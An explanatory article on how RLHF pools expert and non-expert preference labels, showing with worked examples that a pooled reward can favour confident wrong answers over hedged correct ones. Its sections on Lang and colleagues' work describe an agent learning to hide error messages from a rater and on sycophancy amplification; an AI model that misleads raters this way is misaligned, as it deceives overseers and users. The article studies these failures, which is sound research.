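# Pooling expert and non-expert raters when judging factual correctness

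## How comparisons by many raters become one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. A developer shows people pairs of answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. After collecting tens of thousands of these choices or more, the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer people chose. The method suits qualities that people recognise easily but find hard to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone. Factual correctness is harder to judge this way, because an error in a dosage, a proof or a point of tax law may be visible only to someone who knows the subject.

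"Rater" here means anyone who chooses between answers, including those the literature calls annotators, labelers, crowdworkers or teachers. An expert rater can verify the claims in the answers being compared, while a non-expert rater cannot and has to rely on signs such as fluency, length and a confident tone. Expertise depends on the question as well as the rater, so a cardiologist may be an expert rater on one prompt and a non-expert rater on the next. Standard practice is to merge all raters' choices into a pooled reward, a single scoring rule that does not depend on who made which choice.

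### One question and two answers

Suppose a user asks a language model how likely it is that a randomly chosen person who tests positive for a disease has it. The user states that the disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and that the test detects 99% of people who have it and gives a false positive for 1% of those who don't. The model produces two candidate answers. Answer A puts the chance at about 9%, adds that this holds only if the stated figures fit the group the person comes from, and suggests a second test. Answer B puts the chance at 99% because the test is 99% accurate, and adds that the result leaves no real doubt.

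Answer A is correct. Of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and 99 of those test positive; of the 99,900 others, 999 test positive. So 99 of the 1,098 positives, or 9%, are real. Answer B is too high by a factor of eleven, but it reads better. A conflict pair is two answers like these, where the correct one is less confident or less polished. A rater who does the arithmetic will choose A, but one who cannot may well choose B because it is firm and A is hedged. A medical degree does not show whether a rater can do this arithmetic.

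Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reported a similar early case in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They tested their scoring models on a question about US presidential elections. The models scored a fluent, detailed answer that was subtly wrong about the number of electors much higher than an admission of ignorance. Their three most confident mistakes on that test set were all of this type. However, researchers had written the wrong answer by hand, while the models had learned only from machine-written text, so the case may exaggerate how often this happened in ordinary use.

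### From labels to a trained model

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater chose. Some pipelines collect several labels at once. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had each rater rank four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

The labels then serve to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. In practice it is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs this number. What connects scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference in their scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field, give it in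 the usual form. For a prompt x and answers A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B),

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When A and B have equal scores, raters are equally likely to choose either. If A scores 1 point higher, raters choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes none of these chances, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores.

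Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Over n labels, with w marking the chosen answer and l the rejected one, it minimises

loss = −(1/n) Σ log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) ).

A label adds little to the loss if the chosen answer already has the higher score, and a lot if it has the lower one. Suppose 75 of 100 labels for one pair of answers favour A. The loss on that pair alone is smallest when A scores log(75/25), or about 1.1 points, higher than the other answer.

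The last step trains the language model itself. An algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the model so that its answers earn higher scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started from:

maximise (average score) − τ × (divergence from the starting model).

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and that without it the language model can drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses without being any better.

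Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same labels and logistic formula, but replaces the learned score with the log ratio of an answer's probability under the language model being trained to its probability under the starting model. It therefore needs no separate reward model, and errors in the labels pass directly into the language model.

### Where the rater drops out

The loss includes the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not who made the choice. In the example where 75 of 100 labels favor A, A's best-fitting lead is therefore 1.1 points whether every rater picks A three times in four, or 75 raters always pick A and the other 25 always pick B.

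The early pipelines made this simplification deliberately. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons in which a rater reported only the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fitted the same loss to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the OpenAI paper whose approach InstructGPT later followed.

Several labels on the same pair could at least reveal that raters disagree, but most pairs had only one. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so they could get through more comparisons, and drew only 10 to 20% of each rater's work from a shared pool. Ouyang and colleagues also had a single contractor label most comparisons, to limit cost. If one person labels the screening question and picks B, nothing in the dataset shows whether they considered the answer carefully or guessed.

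Researchers can do some of this sorting beforehand through their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. That helps when a question is in an unfamiliar language, but it helps less with the screening question, since a rater who thinks 99% is obviously right has no reason to skip it. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to reward only helpful and honest answers but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. They report that the crowdworkers often preferred answers with links that did not work.

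Some evidence supports ignoring rater identity. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters whose labels they had trained on, so most of what a reward model learned from one set of raters carried over to another. But these figures are averages over prompts of which about 15% were question answering, and such an average can stay high even if raters disagree sharply on the few pairs where the more polished answer is the less correct one.

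### What the early disagreement figures measured

*Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) reports disagreement of 23% to 37% between annotators and researchers, citing the three projects above. These figures date from 2020 to 2022 and concern much weaker models than those now in use.

The two ends of the range match the original papers. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one subset of summaries. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement on roughly 320 examples, which they suspected were a poor sample. The InstructGPT figure, 72.6%, measures how often raters agreed with each other, not with researchers, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also reports. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports even lower agreement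 between authors and raters, 38% to 44% of items. Its raters had to pick the best of several texts, so agreement by chance would have been well below the 50% expected with two options.

None of these figures is a rate of factual error. On the subset where raters matched researchers 77% of the time, the researchers matched each other only 73% of the time. Where the researchers had discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. The task was to summarise posts that a general reader could understand, and the whole post was on the screen, so anyone could check a summary against it. Most of the disagreement therefore did not come from differences in people's ability to verify the claims.

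### Values, slips and the ability to check

Votes can split for three reasons. Raters may value different things: some may prefer brevity and others detail. They may make random errors, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong answer. These errors are independent across raters and favour no particular kind of answer. Or raters may differ in their ability to verify answers, and so in competence, the probability that a rater picks the factually correct answer on a given kind of question.

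In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall verdict on each pair agreed 61.65% of the time. Agreement was higher for other labels that covered helpfulness and safety separately, at 69.00% and 66.53%. This suggests that some of the disagreement over overall verdicts was about how to trade helpfulness against safety, although a narrower question may also just be easier.

Random error shrinks as more raters vote. Where Stiennon and colleagues had enough shared comparisons, the majority of three raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, a modest gain over 72% for one rater. If each rater had disagreed with the researchers independently, and equally often on every pair, the majority of three would have agreed with them about 81% of the time. Some of the disagreements were evidently shared by several raters or concentrated on the hard pairs.

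Unequal ability to verify causes worse problems. Many raters who cannot check the screening question respond to the same misleading sign, B's firm tone, instead of splitting evenly between A and B. Adding more raters of the same kind reinforces this shared error. Freedman and colleagues model teachers of unequal expertise by giving each a reliability parameter, while assuming that all of them judge by one common standard of value. They leave differences in values to social choice theory as a separate problem.

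*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotator. It then separates systematic from random variation, because a model can learn only the systematic kind. This puts differences in values and differences in ability in the same category, and the labels alone may not be enough to tell them apart. A group that reliably prefers short answers and a group that is reliably misled by confident ones both leave a stable pattern in the labels, but the pattern doesn't show which group is mistaken, or whether either is.

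### How much disagreement concerns correctness

The best available count of the causes of disagreement between raters comes from two datasets that kept several labels per pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five raters each). Raters preferred opposite answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out near-ties. The team identified ten causes from 100 such pairs per dataset, and three team members then used these categories to code 50 new pairs from each.

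Length was the most frequent cause of disagreement, present in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32%, prompts with more than one reasonable reading in 20% and 22%, and errors, including invented facts and garbled output, in 14% and 24%. The shares overlap because one pair could have several causes, and agreement between the coders was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Still, over three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as style, complexity or an unclear request, so a pipeline that treats every minority vote as a mistake is wrong about most of them.

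In the same study, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models both on majority votes and on all the individual labels, then used them to score 500 unseen examples from each dataset. The models favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed.

These shares do not show that correctness is a minor issue on technical questions, because the prompts were mostly open-ended requests from real users. More importantly, the sample includes only pairs on which raters disagreed. If all four raters pick answer B to the screening question, the pair counts as agreement and is left out, even if B is wrong. Any study of disagreement therefore undercounts shared errors, especially when every rater makes the same one.

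### Why a label about a fact is evidence

If labels mix taste and fact, it matters what a label is supposed to contribute. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under extension, raters try to choose as the designers would, so the designers may overrule them freely. Under evidence, raters give the designers a reason, independent of the designers' own views, to believe something. Under authority, raters help decide how a system should behave because they represent the wider population, and there need not be a correct answer for them to find.

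The screening question belongs under evidence, because the chance that the person has the disease would still be 9% even if every rater changed their mind. A similar change of mind about whether the model should sound cheerful or neutral would alter what counts as a good answer, or at least what people want. Coyne likewise treats his own example, a judgment about medication dosage, as evidence about an objective matter. The value of such a label, like that of an instrument reading, depends on how closely it follows the thing it measures.

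We can express this as a ratio: the probability that the rater chooses A if A is correct, divided by the probability that they choose A if B is correct. The ratio is large for a rater who works out the sum. It is exactly 1 for a rater who would choose the more confident answer whichever was correct, so that rater's label carries no information about which answer is correct, though it may still accurately record which one they enjoyed reading.

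Coyne argues that labels about facts should come from people with the relevant knowledge, and that a project may exclude everyone else, whereas questions of authority call for a random or representative group. Some prompts raise both kinds of question. Who won the 2020 US election is a question of fact, but he treats whether a model should answer it as a question of authority. He proposes splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own raters and its own way of combining their labels. He leaves open how to weigh the dimensions against one another.

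He considers agreement among raters a good check on factual labels because it suggests that they are converging on a real standard, but agreement is good evidence only when raters reach it independently. Non-expert raters who respond to the same confident tone are not judging independently, yet a group that unanimously answers 99% would pass his check. The loss gives each of their labels the same weight as the label of someone who did the arithmetic, so with enough non-expert labels a pooled reward can rank answer B above answer A.

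## What a pooled reward learns when only some raters can check the facts

The number of non-expert labels needed to rank a wrong answer first depends on how reliable the experts are and how strongly tone sways the non-experts. In an example with invented but moderate numbers, 20% of the raters on one kind of question are experts, who pick the correct answer 95% of the time and ignore tone. The other 80% are non-experts, who cannot tell which answer is correct and pick the more confident one 65% of the time.

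Take a conflict pair, such as the two answers to the screening question. The more confident answer is wrong, so a non-expert rater picks the correct one only 35% of the time. If each label comes from a randomly chosen rater, the share of labels favouring the correct answer is

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.19 + 0.28 = 0.47.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, call this average over raters the pooled win probability. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the raters only through this number. Here the loss is smallest when the wrong answer scores log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12 points, higher than the correct one, even though the experts almost never erred and nobody preferred a wrong answer for being wrong. As Liu and colleagues point out, the standard formula assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism. In this case it fits a rater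 who picks the correct answer 47% of the time, although no rater in the pool does that.

### The expert share at which the ranking turns

If experts make up a share s of the pool, the correct answer gets 0.95s + 0.35(1 − s), or 0.35 + 0.6s, of the labels on a conflict pair. This equals one half at s = 0.25, so the pooled reward ranks the wrong answer higher when experts make up less than 25% of the pool and the correct answer higher when they make up more.

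For other numbers, let e be the amount by which the experts' competence exceeds 50%, and t the amount by which the non-experts' rate of picking the confident answer exceeds 50%. The ranking turns at

s = t / (e + t),

which here is 0.15 / (0.45 + 0.15). If non-experts picked the confident answer only 55% of the time, 10% experts would be enough. If they picked it 80% of the time, it would take 40%. Better experts help much less: raising their competence from 95% to a perfect 100% lowers the threshold only from 25% to 23%.

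The expert share varies with the question, so the same pool might be well above the threshold on household arithmetic and far below it on drug interactions. With 5% experts, the correct answer would get 38% of the labels.

### A reward with two features

A reward model does not store a separate score for every answer. It picks up features that predict the labels and applies them to answers nobody has rated. The simplest version has two features:

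score = a × (1 if the answer is correct) + b × (1 if it is confident).

This is optimistic, because it assumes that the reward model can identify correct answers at all. The pool's choices on the four possible kinds of pair follow from the same assumptions as before.

| How the two answers differ | Choice counted | Experts | Non-experts | Pool | Lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in correctness | the correct one | 95% | 50% | 59% | 0.36 |
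| Only in confidence | the confident one | 50% | 65% | 62% | 0.49 |
| The correct one is also more confident | the correct one | 95% | 65% | 71% | 0.90 |
| Conflict pair | the correct one | 95% | 35% | 47% | −0.12 |

The pairs that differ in only one respect give the coefficients directly. The coefficient for correctness, a, is about 0.36 and the one for confidence, b, is about 0.49, so the pooled reward gives more weight to confidence than to correctness. These coefficients predict that the correct answer wins 46.9% of the labels on conflict pairs and 70.1% when it is also the more confident one, close to the pool's actual 47% and 71%. Fitting all four kinds of pair together, in equal numbers, gives 0.38 for a and 0.50 for b. A reward fitted to the experts alone would have coefficients of 2.94 for correctness and 0 for confidence.

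The 0.49 comes from pairs where both answers are correct or both are wrong. Preferring the firmer of two correct answers is a matter of taste, not a mistake. But a single score has to add the two features together, so this preference carries over to conflict pairs, where it counts against the correct answer. That would happen even if the training data contained no conflict pairs.

### Why random error is less harmful

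Suppose the 80% who cannot judge correctness tossed a coin instead of following tone. On a conflict pair, the correct answer would then get 0.19 + 0.40 = 59% of the labels and score 0.36 points higher than the other answer, compared with 2.94 points higher if only experts labelled. Even if 99% of the pool tossed coins, the correct answer would get slightly more than half of the labels. Random error shrinks score differences towards zero but does not reverse them, provided that some raters do better than chance.

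*Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares the crowd and expert labels in MultiPref, describes the field as usually treating raters as noisy instruments that all measure one quantity. If this were right, the remedy would be to collect more labels. With about 120 labels, an observed share of 59% is two standard errors above one half.

When shared error leads the pool to favor a wrong answer, collecting more labels makes the fitted scores more likely to favor it too. A single label from the 20/80 pool favors the wrong answer 53% of the time. With 101 independent labels, the fitted scores rank it higher in about 73% of datasets, and with 1,001 labels, in about 97%. The extra labels reduce sampling noise but don't change the pool's preference. Replacing each pair's labels with their majority vote before training does not help either, because it turns a narrow preference for the wrong answer into a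 unanimous one.

A larger reward model does not solve the problem either. Dong and colleagues split the avoidable part of the training loss into two terms. One comes from a representation too coarse to tell some answers apart, and it shrinks as the representation gets richer. The other comes from pooled preferences that no single score can reproduce, and a richer representation can increase it by exposing more of these preferences. In their example, three answers form a circle in which each answer beats the next one in two thirds of comparisons. The log-odds around the circle add up to about 2.08, but score differences around any circle must add up to 0. They show that DPO faces the same trade-off.

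In the 20/80 pool, even this warning sign is missing. The log-odds add up to 0.005 around the cycle from the correct hedged answer to the wrong confident one, then to a correct confident one and back. A single score fits the pool almost perfectly, so a developer can't tell from the fit that the ranking is wrong. Checking the reward model against fresh labels from the same raters would also mislead the developer. On conflict pairs, a model that ranked the wrong answer first would agree with 53% of the new labels, compared with 47% for a model that ranked the correct answer first.

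### The voting rule inside the loss

Real data contain many answers to a prompt, and raters differ in more ways than these two groups do. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses this more general case. It defines hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, a momentary lapse, or the labelling instructions the rater received. What a rater knows about the question also fits this definition.

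They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to such data orders answers by their Borda count. This is a version of a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of an answer is its average chance of winning against the other candidates:

Borda(A) = average over candidates C of P(A preferred to C).

The theorem then states that A scores higher than B exactly when Borda(A) is greater than Borda(B). It assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward that can give each answer any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, allow pairs drawn from any distribution of candidates and weight the average by that distribution. They trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

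The proof is short. At the best-fitting scores, no small change to any one score can lower the loss. This requires that, for every answer A,

Borda(A) = average over candidates C of σ( r(A) − r(C) ).

The right-hand side increases with r(A), so one answer scores higher than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Actual reward models follow this rule only approximately, because they are trained on finite data and have to generalise across prompts.

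In the 20/80 pool, with all four kinds of answer equally common, the Borda counts are 60.5% for correct and confident answers, 51.5% for wrong and confident ones, 48.5% for correct and hedged ones, and 39.5% for wrong and hedged ones. The wrong confident answer leads the correct hedged one by 3 points, and in this example the lead is the same whatever mix of candidates the two are compared with. In general, the lead can depend on the mix. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned scores can put some pair in the wrong order even when the majority of labels on every pair favours the answer with the higher average value to raters.

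The rule also does not account for how much is at stake for a rater. Each rater contributes to an answer's Borda count only the percentile at which they place that answer. An expert who sees that an answer recommends a fatal dose can only rank it last, which counts the same as a non-expert ranking it last because it is dull. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward ranks that information low even though it matters a great deal to a minority.

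One could instead try to recover the average of the raters' underlying scores. If we read reliable choices as strong preferences, the experts give the correct answer a lead of 2.94 points and the non-experts give the confident wrong answer a lead of 0.62. On a conflict pair, the average is 0.2 × 2.94 − 0.8 × 0.62, or about 0.09 points in favour of the correct answer, whereas the pooled reward put that answer 0.12 points behind. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover this average, or even its ordering, from anonymous comparisons. The average is also the wrong target for questions of fact. With 10% experts, it too would favour the wrong answer.

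One of their more reassuring results is that if hidden context adds noise that is independent and identically distributed across answers, then under a mild condition on the shape of the noise distribution, the learned order matches the order of average value. Raters who choose at random have much the same effect as this noise. A bias towards confident answers is not noise of this kind, because it helps some answers and not others.

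### What a distribution of scores can detect

Siththaranjan and colleagues respond with distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. Their simpler version uses a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, so that

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version spreads probability over a fixed grid of scores. The spread is meant to capture disagreement that would remain with unlimited data. A summary figure, r², gives the share of the total variation in scores that the answers themselves explain, and hidden context accounts for the rest.

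They tested this on Anthropic's public preference data, where raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 on the two combined. The lower combined value shows that the method detected the mixture of instructions, even though nothing in its input indicated that there was one.

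The team also scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalises answers that raters might strongly object to. On prompts designed to defeat safety training, an ordinary reward model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the grid version using this cautious scoring. Accuracy at predicting helpfulness labels fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

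Hidden expertise is harder to detect. If we apply the normal version to the 20/80 pool, one common spread for all answers reproduces every percentage in the table to within a point, and r² is about 0.07. It stays at about 0.07 if we remove the experts, and falls to 0.03 if we keep them and have everyone else choose at random. A low r² shows that something outside the answers affects the labels, but it doesn't distinguish a pool with a knowledgeable minority from one with no knowledge. r² is also lower for harmless random error than for harmful shared error.

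Scoring answers by the bottom of their range also fails to put the correct answer first. When the spreads are equal, a low percentile ranks the answers in the same order as their means, so the confident wrong answer stays ahead. Caution worked on the harmful prompts because the designers knew that the model should hold back when raters might object to a reply as harmful. Disagreement about a fact doesn't indicate which answer to favor. A correct answer that most people find implausible may divide raters as much as a popular mistake does, and a rule that marks down disputed answers would then mark down both.

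### Raters who see only part of what happened

So far the non-experts' pull towards confident answers has been an assumption. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives similar behaviour from a rater who values the right things but cannot see everything. In its model, the rater sees only a partial record of an AI agent carrying out a task, such as a log. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened in each of two records and compares them by how valuable those events would be. The standard algorithm treats each choice as a judgment of the actual events. If comparisons are unlimited and the events fully determine the record, it therefore learns how good each episode looks to the rater. A non-expert rater is in a similar position, able to read the whole answer but not to see whether it is true.

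Lang and colleagues measure two kinds of misjudgment. Overestimation is the amount by which an episode looks better than it is, and underestimation the amount by which it looks worse. From these they define two failures, each relative to some reference behaviour:

- Deceptive inflation: average overestimation rises, and so does the apparent value.
- Overjustification: average underestimation falls, but so does the true value.

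They prove that a behaviour that is optimal for appearance but not in fact must show at least one of these failures when compared with one that is optimal in fact but not for appearance. The proof requires each course of events to produce exactly one record.

Two software installations illustrate the failures. In both, what the agent learns to do depends on how the rater interprets missing information. In the first, the agent can add a command that hides error messages. A rater who finds no error in the log may suspect that the agent hid one, but if that suspicion is weak enough, training favours hiding errors. In the second, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the rater tends to take the lack of a message as a sign that the agent skipped the step, training favours a long log that the rater finds tiresome.

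The screening question fits the same scheme. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and a non-expert rater believes that confident answers are right 70% of the time and hedged ones 50%. If a model switches from answer A, which is correct but hedged, to answer B, which is wrong but confident, its apparent value rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and its average overestimation rises from 0 to 0.7, which is deceptive inflation. The switch also meets the definition of overjustification, because underestimation falls from 0.5 to 0 and true value falls from 1 to 0, even though B contains no justification. The dead links that Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers tended to prefer look like inflation too, because an answer with a link seems sourced if the rater doesn't click on it.

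The model has a single rater, so it describes the non-expert 80% better than the mixed pool, where expert labels push the reward in the opposite direction. It also assumes that this rater chooses consistently given their beliefs. Lang and colleagues accept that real raters don't, but they consider the assumption optimistic because real raters are likely to cause problems at least as bad. Their argument also applies to DPO.

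Knowing the rater's beliefs can help. In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues gave the learner the rater's exact beliefs, and it found the best behaviour in three, while the standard method found it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was not enough to determine what the rater valued. The same problem caused the one failure. A successful installation in that simulation produced the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback could reveal how much the rater minded the suppression.

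### Reading a label through the rater's beliefs

Lang and Forré (2025) develop a more realistic form of this remedy in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. People rarely imagine complete sequences of events, so Lang and Forré model a rater's belief as a list of features and how strongly each seems to be present. A rater judges an answer by the features they believe it has, which may differ from those it really has. One reason Lang and Forré give for this difference is lack of competence. For example, someone may be unable to tell whether a proof is correct even when they can see all of it.

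One of their examples concerns code that varies in four respects: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. A rater judges four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because the rater believes none of the four is vulnerable, the feedback carries no information about how bad a vulnerability is. A reward that favours vulnerable code fits the labels as well as the true reward does. If the rater also judges a fifth piece and notices the vulnerability in it, the feedback determines the weight of every feature. The learner can then score the misjudged piece correctly, as long as it knows what the rater believed about each piece.

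In general, the feedback is sufficient if the features of every possible answer can be written as a weighted combination of raters' beliefs about the answers they saw. Lang and Forré do not expect anyone to know these beliefs exactly. They show that a broader model of beliefs can replace the true one if it can represent everything the true one can and the feedback still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large language model, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

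On the screening question, this approach would change what a vote for answer B is evidence of. The non-expert rater wanted a correct answer and mistakenly thought B was correct, so the vote is good evidence that the rater values correctness but poor evidence that B is correct. Modelling beliefs can therefore recover what raters want from an answer, but the learner still needs information from another source about which answer is correct.

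### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

A lead of 0.12 points sounds harmless. If a language model chose between the two answers in proportion to the pool's preference, it would give the wrong one 53% of the time. Training goes further than that. The objective that trades average score against divergence from the starting model has an exact ideal solution, in which each answer's probability is

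(its starting probability) × e^(score/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

As before, τ is the weight of the penalty for divergence. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, then with a lead of 0.12 the trained model gives the wrong answer 53% of the time at τ = 1, 77% at τ = 0.1 and 98% at τ = 0.03. If the starting model is correct 90% of the time, the wrong answer's share still rises from 10% to 27% at τ = 0.1 and to 86% at τ = 0.03. Halpern and colleagues also point out that, for voting rules in general, an aggregation error that looks minor in the reward can become large in the trained model.

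Another common method, best-of-N, draws N answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a small lead for a wrong answer does as much damage as a large one. If one answer in ten is wrong and confident, the rest are correct and hedged, and every wrong answer scores even slightly higher than every correct one, the method returns a wrong answer 81% of the time with N = 16.

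Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, state when this kind of growth occurs. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any property of answers. For a property g, which equals 1 if an answer has it and 0 if not, training changes its frequency by

Cov( g, e^(score/τ) ) / average of e^(score/τ),

with the covariance and the average both taken over the starting model's answers. The property becomes more common if answers that have it tend to receive more of this exponential weight. Under weak optimisation the condition reduces to a comparison of averages: the property spreads if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it.

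In their experiments, the reward favoured agreement on a nontrivial fraction of prompts in benchmark datasets, and these reward gaps predicted which way behaviour drifted. The team also derived a correction that penalises agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. A similar penalty on confidence would be harder to justify, since many correct answers should be stated firmly.

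### When pooling does no harm

Pooling is safe on conflict pairs if the share of experts is above the threshold, or if the other raters' mistakes are random. It also does little damage where the starting model almost never gives the wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues show that a property's frequency changes in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its starting frequency, so it hardly changes if p is close to zero. This protection weakens as optimisation gets stronger, as happened with the starting model that was correct 90% of the time.

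The effect also depends on how often the starting model's correct and wrong answers sound confident. Under the two-feature reward, an answer gets 0.36 points for being correct and 0.49 for being confident. Weak optimisation would therefore make errors more common only if the share of confident answers were at least 74 percentage points (0.36/0.49) higher among wrong answers than among correct ones. If both kinds of answer sound confident equally often, the same biased pool makes the model correct more often, though much less efficiently than the experts alone would. Stronger optimisation can still increase errors even when correct answers score higher on average, because a few wrong answers with very high scores can come to dominate the exponential weight.

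On many factual questions the model can state the correct answer firmly, and the pooled reward scores that answer highest. Pooling does the most harm when the model cannot give a firm, correct answer, either because the truth needs a caveat, as on the screening question, or because the model does not know and the honest answer is to say so. The elections question that misled Bai and colleagues' reward models was an example of the latter.

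## How expert and non-expert labels differ in practice

The 20/80 pool used invented figures, with experts right 95% of the time and non-experts choosing the more confident answer 65% of the time. Several studies have measured similar quantities by comparing ordinary labels with a more careful check or with known correct answers. They support the idea that tone hides errors from people who cannot or do not check them. They also suggest that real experts are right much less than 95% of the time on the hardest questions, and that non-experts may choose the more confident answer less than 65% of the time on average.

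### Errors that crowdworkers miss

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides errors. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. To vary the style, they instructed the models to answer cautiously, as if they did not know the topic, or assertively and persuasively, as if they knew it well. Two other instructions asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline version had no style instruction. Crowdworkers who could not see the instructions then marked factual errors and other faults in 1,500 answers. They were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

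A change of tone may also change how many errors a model makes, so the authors checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group reported an error. An inconsistency is a place where the answer misstates something in the request, such as the article it should summarise.

| Style of answer | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, authors | Inconsistencies, crowd | Inconsistencies, authors |
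|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The authors marked factual errors in assertive answers eleven times as often as the crowdworkers did, a gap of 22 percentage points. In cautious answers, they marked them less than twice as often, a gap of 5 points. If the authors divided their 300 checks evenly among the five versions, each version had about 60, which makes their rates uncertain by roughly 5 points either way. The gap on assertive answers is far larger than that uncertainty, but the gap on cautious answers is about the same size.

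The weakness of this comparison is that the "experts" were the authors. They had designed the experiment, could probably recognise an assertive answer, and concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. They also may not have known more than the crowdworkers about the products and household tasks in question. The inconsistency columns suggest that much of their advantage came from taking more care. Anyone can compare a summary with the article on the screen, yet the crowdworkers missed inconsistencies almost as badly as factual errors. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of roughly £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair.

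In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues measured how much errors affect overall scores. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 texts, and another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by their own standards. In a regression of the scores on the errors, refusals had the most weight, and factual errors and inconsistencies had much less. An error can therefore have little effect on an overall score even when some raters are able to find it. Across all styles, raters' scores for assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't show which judgment influenced the other. Scores followed specific errors more closely when raters had just looked for those errors, so a checklist may help raters who are able to check.

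### What time and web access can replace

Searching the web does not always make up for missing knowledge. For GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, David Rein and colleagues (2023) had specialists write 448 hard-to-look-up, four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held a PhD in the question's field, or were studying for one, answered 65% correctly, or 74% discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

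If everyone who didn't know an answer guessed, the experts knew 53% of the answers and the non-experts 12%. With only two options, the experts would be right 77% of the time and the non-experts 56%. The 95% competence assumed for experts in the 20/80 pool is therefore too high for questions this hard. If experts were right 77% of the time and non-experts still chose the confident but wrong answer 65% of the time, experts would have to make up at least 36% of the pool, rather than 25%, for the pooled reward to rank the correct answer higher. These estimates are rough because GPQA tests how well people answer questions, not how well they compare two written answers, which give a rater more to check but also more that could mislead them.

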